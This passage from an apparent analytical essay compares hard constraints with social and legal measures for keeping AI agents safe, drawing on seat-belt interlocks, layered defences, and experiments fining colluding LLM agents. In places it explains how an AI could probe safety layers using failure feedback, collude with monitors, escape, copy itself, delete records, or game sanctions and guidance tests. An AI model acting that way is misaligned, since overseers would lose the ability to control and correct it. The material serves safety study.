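A third of drivers told interviewers that somebody had disabled their interlock, most often by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 per cent got round it at least sometimes, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. This is displacement, since drivers found new tricks when the interlock stopped the old ones. The other 54 per cent reported neither, close to the 51 per cent of people observers saw wearing at least a lap belt at the end of the year.

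Even in November, full belt use was about eight times as high in the 1974 cars as in the 1973 ones. A redesigned belt in the newer cars explains some of the difference, but the constraint was still far more effective than a buzzer, even though nearly half of drivers had learned to defeat it.

The seat belt interlock was also far more unpopular. Among the drivers interviewed, 59 per cent viewed it unfavourably and 19 per cent had experienced a malfunction, most often a car that wouldn't start even with the belt fastened. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop a car from starting, and that manufacturers had only about six months' warning of the rule. Congress received more letters of complaint about the interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor.

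In 1974, after a backlash against seat-belt interlocks, Congress prohibited the regulator from requiring them or the weaker continuous buzzers, and allowed drivers and dealers to remove existing interlocks. A light and chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced these measures. In a test with rental cars, 13.1 per cent of drivers wore both belts with the new reminder and 12.8 per cent with no reminder. Thirty years later, the National Academies reported that the law still prevented the regulator from requiring such technology.

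The hypothesis predicts the drivers' tricks but not the decision by Congress, which used its ordinary powers rather than a loophole. The episode also weakens premise 5, that hard constraints don't depend on goodwill. They may not depend on the goodwill of the system they constrain, but they do depend on the goodwill of whoever can remove them. The drivers were constrained but could also remove the constraint, because they owned the cars and could reach the plug. Designers can put a constraint beyond an AI agent's reach, but the company running the agent can usually still switch it off.

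A company will have a strong reason to remove a constraint that prevents much useful work, as CaMeL's security policies did on the banking tasks. An agent might also learn to gain more freedom by blaming its failures on the constraint. Making a constraint less of a nuisance is therefore part of making it secure. Regulators introduced the seat-belt interlock with very little testing, and a year of trials might have revealed that groceries on a seat could stop a car from starting.

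### What imperfect layers can do

An imperfect constraint can still be useful. titotal argued that each added constraint can make an AI takeover less likely even if none rules it out, and Buterin expected smart contracts to need several imperfect defences for the same reason. Safety engineers compare such defences to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but an accident happens only if the holes line up.

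Suppose an AI agent works behind three layers: restricted file permissions, a network block, and a person who approves its messages. Each layer fails to stop a harmful action 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 per cent, which is one in 8,000. With a single layer it would be one in 20.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of the time a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator's password, breaks all three layers at once. The chance of total failure becomes

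0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

or about 2 per cent, roughly 160 times as high as before. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the password, so another layer that depends on it hardly helps.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.0125% |
| Three layers with a shared cause | 2.01% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same shared cause | 2.00% |
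| Three layers, with the shared cause half as likely | 1.01% |
| Three layers with a shared cause, plus a fourth that it doesn't affect | 0.10% |

A safety layer that fails independently of the others adds more protection than any number of layers that can all fail from the same cause. Shared causes can be hard to spot, however. Three security products may use the same piece of software, or three teams may make the same wrong assumption about what an agent can do.

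### Can an optimiser line up the holes?

The calculation assumes that failures are accidental, but an optimiser may choose an action because it gets through all three layers. If one possible action in 8,000 would get through, a system that considers 100,000 actions will have about a dozen such actions to choose from. If it can predict which ones they are, the three layers offer little protection.

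A system that can't predict what the safety layers will block has to experiment, and the number of attempts it needs depends heavily on the feedback it gets. Suppose a harmful plan has three separate parts, one to get past each layer, and each attempt at a part has a 5 per cent chance of working. If the system learns only whether the whole plan succeeded, it will need 8,000 attempts on average. If it also learns which layer stopped it, it can solve the parts one at a time, at about 20 attempts each, or 60 in all. Designers can therefore make the search much harder by not revealing why an action failed.

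Even the quicker search involves about 57 failures. If each has a 10 per cent chance of alerting somebody who shuts the system down, the system has about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through all 57 without being shut down. Layers therefore help expose an attack as well as stop it, if somebody responds in time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that an AI might concentrate its harmful actions in a period too short for anyone to react.

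Carlsmith thinks restricting an advanced AI's options is difficult mainly because it may use strategies that people could not have thought of or cannot recognise as they happen. Developers could ask other AIs to look for such strategies, but those AIs might collude with the one they are checking. They could approve its harmful actions, or deliberately leave weaknesses in an environment they were meant to test. If copies of one model do the work, monitor it and test the defences, that model's goals can cause all three to fail.

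A more capable model can also make every layer less reliable at once. Suppose each of three layers fails 5 per cent of the time against today's model and 30 per cent of the time against its successor. Even if the failures stay independent, the chance that all three fail rises from 0.0125 per cent to 2.7 per cent, more than 200 times as high. Developers who had tested the layers only on the older model would overestimate the reliability of all three.

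Different layers can require very different abilities to defeat. Skill at misleading a human reviewer doesn't help an AI escape from a computer with no network connection. Benchmark experiments also suggest that design matters as much as ability. Thaman's blocks worked much better together than separately, and Wang and colleagues' patches held up best in benchmarks that kept the agent apart from the scorer. Running the agent and scorer in the same place gives different protections a shared cause of failure. These results come from known kinds of cheating by current models, so they can't show that separation would hold against a superintelligence.

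Carlsmith thinks that restricting an AI's options is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent, and that developers of superintelligence will also need a reliable way to shape its motives. Even an imperfect restriction can change whether an AI has reason to attempt an escape. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 10. If escape has a 50 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 50 on average, so the AI does better by trying. If several imperfect restrictions together reduce that chance to 5 per cent, an attempt is worth only 5, and cooperation is the better choice. The restrictions deter such an AI only if it weighs the risk correctly and still has something to gain by cooperating.

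## What can social and institutional measures do that hard constraints cannot?

Social measures can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, because a court or supervisor can judge a new case, whereas a hard constraint blocks only what its designers specified. People can also change a rule that turns out to be wrong. Sanctions can be much more effective than instructions. In one simulated market, fines and suspensions cut severe collusion between AI agents from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, while a written ban made little difference. But a sanction deters only a system that overseers can catch and that has something to lose. Both conditions get harder to meet as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them.

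### The vase in the robot's path

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. Hardly any contracts are complete. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas and that the farmer doesn't intend to deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the reward given to an AI system is also an incomplete contract. Even when designers could foresee a situation, writing it into the reward may take too much effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard flawed rewards as normal, even when the engineering is careful.

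The main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns a route while the room is empty, and when somebody later puts a vase on that route, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk round the vase. The worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but the worker knows that the employer could deduct the damage from their pay or fire them, and that other people would hear about it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Many of them come from custom, and courts decide the unclear cases.

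Designers could penalise a robot that moves boxes for breaking things, but the right behaviour depends on the circumstances. A broken vase hardly matters if the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, but it may matter a great deal if the vase is sacred to those patients. A fence around the vase, which is a hard constraint, would protect it in both cases, even if that delays the equipment.

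Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a weakness in the analogy. People respect implied terms partly because employers, courts and neighbours can punish them for not doing so, and such outside penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". The paper suggests copying the way people internalise penalties as guilt or shame. An AI system would predict which actions a community would condemn and count the condemnation as a loss. That would be a trained disposition, and the prediction would be another proxy. A strong optimiser could then favour actions that the predictor wrongly classes as acceptable, or that people would condemn only if they found out.

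### Rules that keep changing

Hadfield (2025) extended this argument in a later talk, *Alignment is social*. Developers usually treat values as something inside people's heads. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a model on the replies. Hadfield thinks this misdescribes human societies, where groups decide together what is acceptable by arguing, gossiping, punishing and going to court. These decisions can change quickly, as they did with mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained mainly on text from before the pandemic, which might still treat working from home as unprofessional.

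Hadfield wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar group. People do this largely by noticing what others punish. A fixed list of values is a poor substitute. One image generator had apparently learned that it was bad to draw only white men, and it wrongly applied this rule to pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have seen that the rule didn't fit, or would have asked what the picture was for. Hadfield's research group is testing whether AI agents that join an established community learn its rules better if they pay special attention to punishment. Some of the rules are deliberately silly, with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, so an agent can't deduce them from general principles.

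A system with normative competence could keep up with changing norms without anybody rewriting its constraints. But knowing a community's rules doesn't give a system a reason to follow them. A system that can predict exactly what people punish can also predict what they overlook, so normative competence would make a badly motivated system better at gaming the rules.

Hadfield's talk also proposed institutions to go with the ability. Human courts are too slow for AI agents that act in seconds, so agents might consult a digital service for a ruling before they act. Juries of ordinary citizens could judge which behaviour is acceptable, and developers could train models on their verdicts.

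An audience member argued that institutions have stayed roughly in line with what people want partly because they need people to run them. If AI agents did that work, institutions could drift away from the public or serve whoever controlled the agents. Hadfield replied that an AI system can follow human institutions without taking part in them, but conceded that corporations, which are also artificial entities, have gained a large influence over American politics. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to rely mainly on institutions, because AI systems could end up changing the institutions meant to govern them.

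### AI systems that follow the law

In most societies, the law is the most detailed account of what is forbidden. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes building AI systems that follow the law themselves, in addition to regulating the companies that make them. An AI agent selling a product, for example, would avoid any claim that would be fraud if a human made it. AI systems could also use judges' methods of interpretation to apply a developer's vague safety rules to new cases. Developers could also borrow legal structures such as the law of agency, under which an employee must sometimes check with the employer before going ahead.

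The main attraction of social and institutional measures is legitimacy. Private companies write most of the principles that guide today's AI systems, with little public involvement, whereas legislatures and courts make and update law through procedures that the public can influence. Kolt and colleagues nevertheless call legal compliance only a lower bound on good behaviour, because plenty of harmful conduct is legal and some laws are unjust.

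Cullen O'Keefe, one of the co-authors, had earlier argued for "law-following AI" by showing what could go wrong with an agent that serves only its owner. Suppose a court orders the owner to make the agent stop doing something profitable, and the owner gives the instruction but hopes the agent will ignore it. An agent that acts on its owner's real wishes will carry on, and the owner can tell the court that compliance was impossible, which is a recognised defence to contempt. A capable agent might also delete its records or run copies of itself elsewhere, leaving no evidence against anyone. Punishing the owner doesn't solve this, so O'Keefe wants the agent to treat the law as a limit on what it will do for its owner.

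Laws have loopholes, and AI systems can find them, as Liu and colleagues' model did. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems might exploit legal flaws that nobody has noticed, and that developers who train for high scores on a compliance test could get systems that break the law in ways the test misses. They propose building systems that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, instead of treating it as a set of penalties to avoid. It is not yet known whether training can produce such a system, which is the same question as whether it can produce one that isn't inclined to game its tests.

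Legislators also wrote most laws for people, with human speed and numbers and imperfect enforcement in mind. A million AI agents could cause harm together even if each one acted legally. Strict compliance could also cause harm, for example if a self-driving car never exceeded the speed limit, even when taking someone to a hospital in an emergency.

Kolt and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that the approach can extend to superintelligence, because law already governs multinational companies and huge bureaucracies. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies consist of people, whom courts can imprison and who sometimes report their employers.

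### Giving AI systems something to lose

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what happens if training fails and an AI system has goals that conflict with people's. Under current law, such a system has little reason to cooperate. It can't own anything, nobody has to keep a promise to it, and its developers can retrain it or switch it off at any time. People who know this have a reason to act against the system before it acts against them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

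Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the basic rights of private law, so that they could make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then gain from trade year after year, and they would lose those gains in a conflict. In the earlier escape example, an even chance of escape was worth 50 to the AI and cooperation only 10, and these rights are meant to raise the value of cooperation above 50.

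The proposal doesn't assume that AI systems are conscious. Hadfield explains that legal personhood determines only who can sue and be sued. If an AI agent broke a contract with a supplier, the supplier could take the agent's assets without first finding out who owns it. Hadfield expects the law to adopt this approach because it is convenient, which is also why corporations became legal persons. The alternative is to trace every agent back to a responsible human or company, which would require registration systems that don't yet exist.

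Property rights give an AI system something to lose, but they also give it more power, because it could use its money to hire people, rent computers and pay for lobbying. The gains from trade could also run out. If human work became worth less to an AI system than the land and energy that people use, it could profit by ending the arrangement. Rights therefore look most promising for systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but still need what people can offer.

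### Fines for colluding AI agents

Even a well-motivated agent can do harm in a group. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should design institutions for groups of agents rather than rely on aligning each agent separately. In the paper's terms, a norm tells an agent what it must do, as a prompt does, while a rule adds a sanction for disobeying. People often follow norms without formal sanctions because of conscience or concern for their reputation. AI systems may have neither, so Pierucci and colleagues rely entirely on sanctions.

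Their institution is a public chart of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, with the evidence needed to move an agent from one to another. Software monitors the agents and applies the chart. A chart with only "active" and "suspended" would be simpler, but the penalty for a small irregularity would be as harsh as for a cartel.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round they chose how much of each to make, and the price of a product fell as its total output rose. The agents aimed to maximise profit and could see past prices and sales, but they couldn't talk to each other. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so both would earn more if they stayed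 out of each other's market. Dividing the market this way is a form of collusion and raises prices for buyers.

The experiment copied an earlier one in which the price was 100 minus half the total output. A unit cost a firm 40 to make in its better product and 50 in the other. If the firms compete, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market and each sets the most profitable output, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Collusion is therefore worth about 356 per round to each firm, and a sanction deters it if

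probability of detection × sanction ≥ 356

The lowest fine in the experiment was 35 per cent of a round's profit, or 630 for a colluding firm. That is enough to deter collusion if the software detects it about 56 per cent of the time. The highest fine was the whole profit, so a detection rate of about 20 per cent would be enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. They used three small, fast models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both against themselves and each other. The first arrangement had no governance. The second added a written ban on collusion to each agent's prompt. In the third, software measured how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised, then issued warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. Firms could earn back good standing.

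| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The small improvement with the written ban could easily be chance. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Sanctions reduced the average score in all six pairings of models. They worked mostly by correcting firms rather than deterring them, since the software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

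This is good evidence that a rule with consequences can work when a prohibition alone fails, but the result probably overstates how much collusion disappeared. The enforcement software and the researchers' collusion score used the same two measures, dominance and specialisation, so a firm that kept both low while still keeping prices high would have counted as a success. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests that real collusion declined, though the fines may explain part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, as English ambulance trusts did with the eight-minute target.

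The agents under sanctions also received a notice every round with their current standing and advice on how to improve it, while the agents with the written ban got no such feedback. A fourth arrangement, with the notices but no fines, would show how much of the effect came from the sanctions themselves. Because the agents' goal was profit, a fine took away what they were trying to get, but an agent with a different goal might simply pay it.

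Pierucci and colleagues also claim, too optimistically, that institutions become more efficient as groups grow. They argue that the number of pairs to check for harmful interactions grows much faster than the number of agents, while designers need to verify the chart of sanctions only once. But designers would have to check the chart again whenever more capable agents joined, because whether a sanction outweighs the gain from misbehaving depends on how well the agents can hide their misbehavior.

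### Safe components in an unsafe organisation

A different argument for social measures comes from the study of industrial accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers concentrate too much on making individual models safer and too little on the organisations that build and use them. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model predicts.) In the disasters the paper discusses, somebody usually knew beforehand about the danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Engineers had warned against launching at low temperatures, but managers at NASA and its contractor were under pressure to go ahead.

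Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. A better model would not have helped, because the bank was willing to adjust the model until it no longer showed the danger.

Kroll and colleagues also stress that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. Verification can show that a component meets its specification, but not what happens when many such components interact. Safeguards can also cause accidents. In 2024, a faulty update to a widely used security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

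Adding a person to the system may not help either. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. People who only watch a machine tend to lose concentration, so they make poor emergency backups. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An AI company that requires a human to approve every action may get someone to blame instead of a safeguard, especially if the human has seconds to decide.

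The paper is compatible with hard constraints. Like the hierarchy of controls, it puts designs that remove a hazard altogether first. But an organisation has to choose such a design, and Kroll and colleagues recommend giving internal critics enough independence and influence to affect that choice. This is difficult to arrange, and experiments have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues see the role as a formality. A company can't install a safety culture the way it installs software, and an inspector may struggle to tell a real one from a good imitation.

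Safety science also overlooks the possibility that a system will work against its operators. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that the people running a system were acting in good faith and trying to avoid failure. This is sensible for reactor operators, but not for an AI agent that gains by getting past a safeguard. Kroll and colleagues reject the debate about catastrophic risks from hypothetical future AI, so they don't say how their lessons would apply to a system like this.

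### When the overseers understand less than the system

All these measures need overseers who can tell what a system has done. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the distinction from a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a boss with the right to overrule an employee can't use that right well without the necessary information. People overseeing a much more capable AI system might keep formal authority but lose real authority.

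If more capable firms in the simulated market hid their collusion so well that the software caught it only 1 per cent of the time, the sanction would have to be at least 35,600 to deter collusion. That is nearly 20 rounds of collusive profit. A firm with only ten rounds' profit saved couldn't pay it in full, so part of the threat would be empty. Poor detection is therefore a bigger problem when firms have little to lose.

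Threats to an agent's reputation may be even weaker deterrents. A person who cheats a small community is stuck with a bad reputation, but an AI agent might start again under a new name. Switching off one copy is also no great loss to a system whose only goal can be pursued by its other copies.

Even automated institutions can be too slow. In the simulated market, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. Five rounds of high prices do limited damage, and a court could order refunds, but no later sanction can undo the release of a dangerous virus.

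Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their ideas about such systems speculative. One idea is to treat a system's willingness to ask for human guidance as a sign of good alignment, because a system loses less by being corrected if its goals already match people's. They also point out that a system could game this test by asking for guidance only where it expected to agree with the answer.

Against a much more capable system, a narrow block has an advantage over a sanction. A computer with no network connection keeps the system offline even if nobody understands what the system is planning. But the people who decide whether to connect the computer need some understanding of those plans, and the system might persuade them to connect it.

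### How rules and blocks depend on each other

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review the terms researchers use for combining hard constraints and social measures in groups of software agents. "Regimentation" means making a forbidden act impossible, "enforcement" means detecting and punishing it, and "meta-governance" means changing the rules when they fail.

The simulated market used all three. The software deducted fines from a firm's profit before the firm could spend it. It enforced suspensions by setting the firm's production to zero, a hard constraint used as a punishment. It also kept a record that it could add to but not alter, so anyone could check why a firm had lost its standing. The researchers handled the meta-governance. They set the fines and thresholds after trial runs and could change them if firms found a way round them.

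Outside a simulation, social rules need similar technical support. A court can't hold anyone responsible for an agent that nobody can identify, so Hadfield wants agents to be registered. A rule against copying a model to another company's computers has little effect if nobody can detect the copy. The shop's complaints agent could lose its refund permission after an audit found that it was paying false claims. That penalty would work even if the agent didn't care about its reputation, because the payment system would refuse its requests.

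Hard constraints need people as much as social measures do. Someone must choose the refund cap, pay for the software that enforces it, check that it works, and resist pressure to raise it during a busy week. The people in charge can also override a technically strong constraint. Congress ended the seat-belt interlock, and Ethereum's users reversed the DAO theft. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Scorpion is the only submarine the US Navy has lost since it introduced a strict programme of hull checks. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.

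An outside institution can make such shortcuts harder. For instance, a law could require a company to get an independent inspector's approval before it reconnects a training system to the internet, and the company could build the switch to require both its own key and the inspector's. The inspector's key would be a hard constraint on the company only as long as the inspector was willing to refuse.
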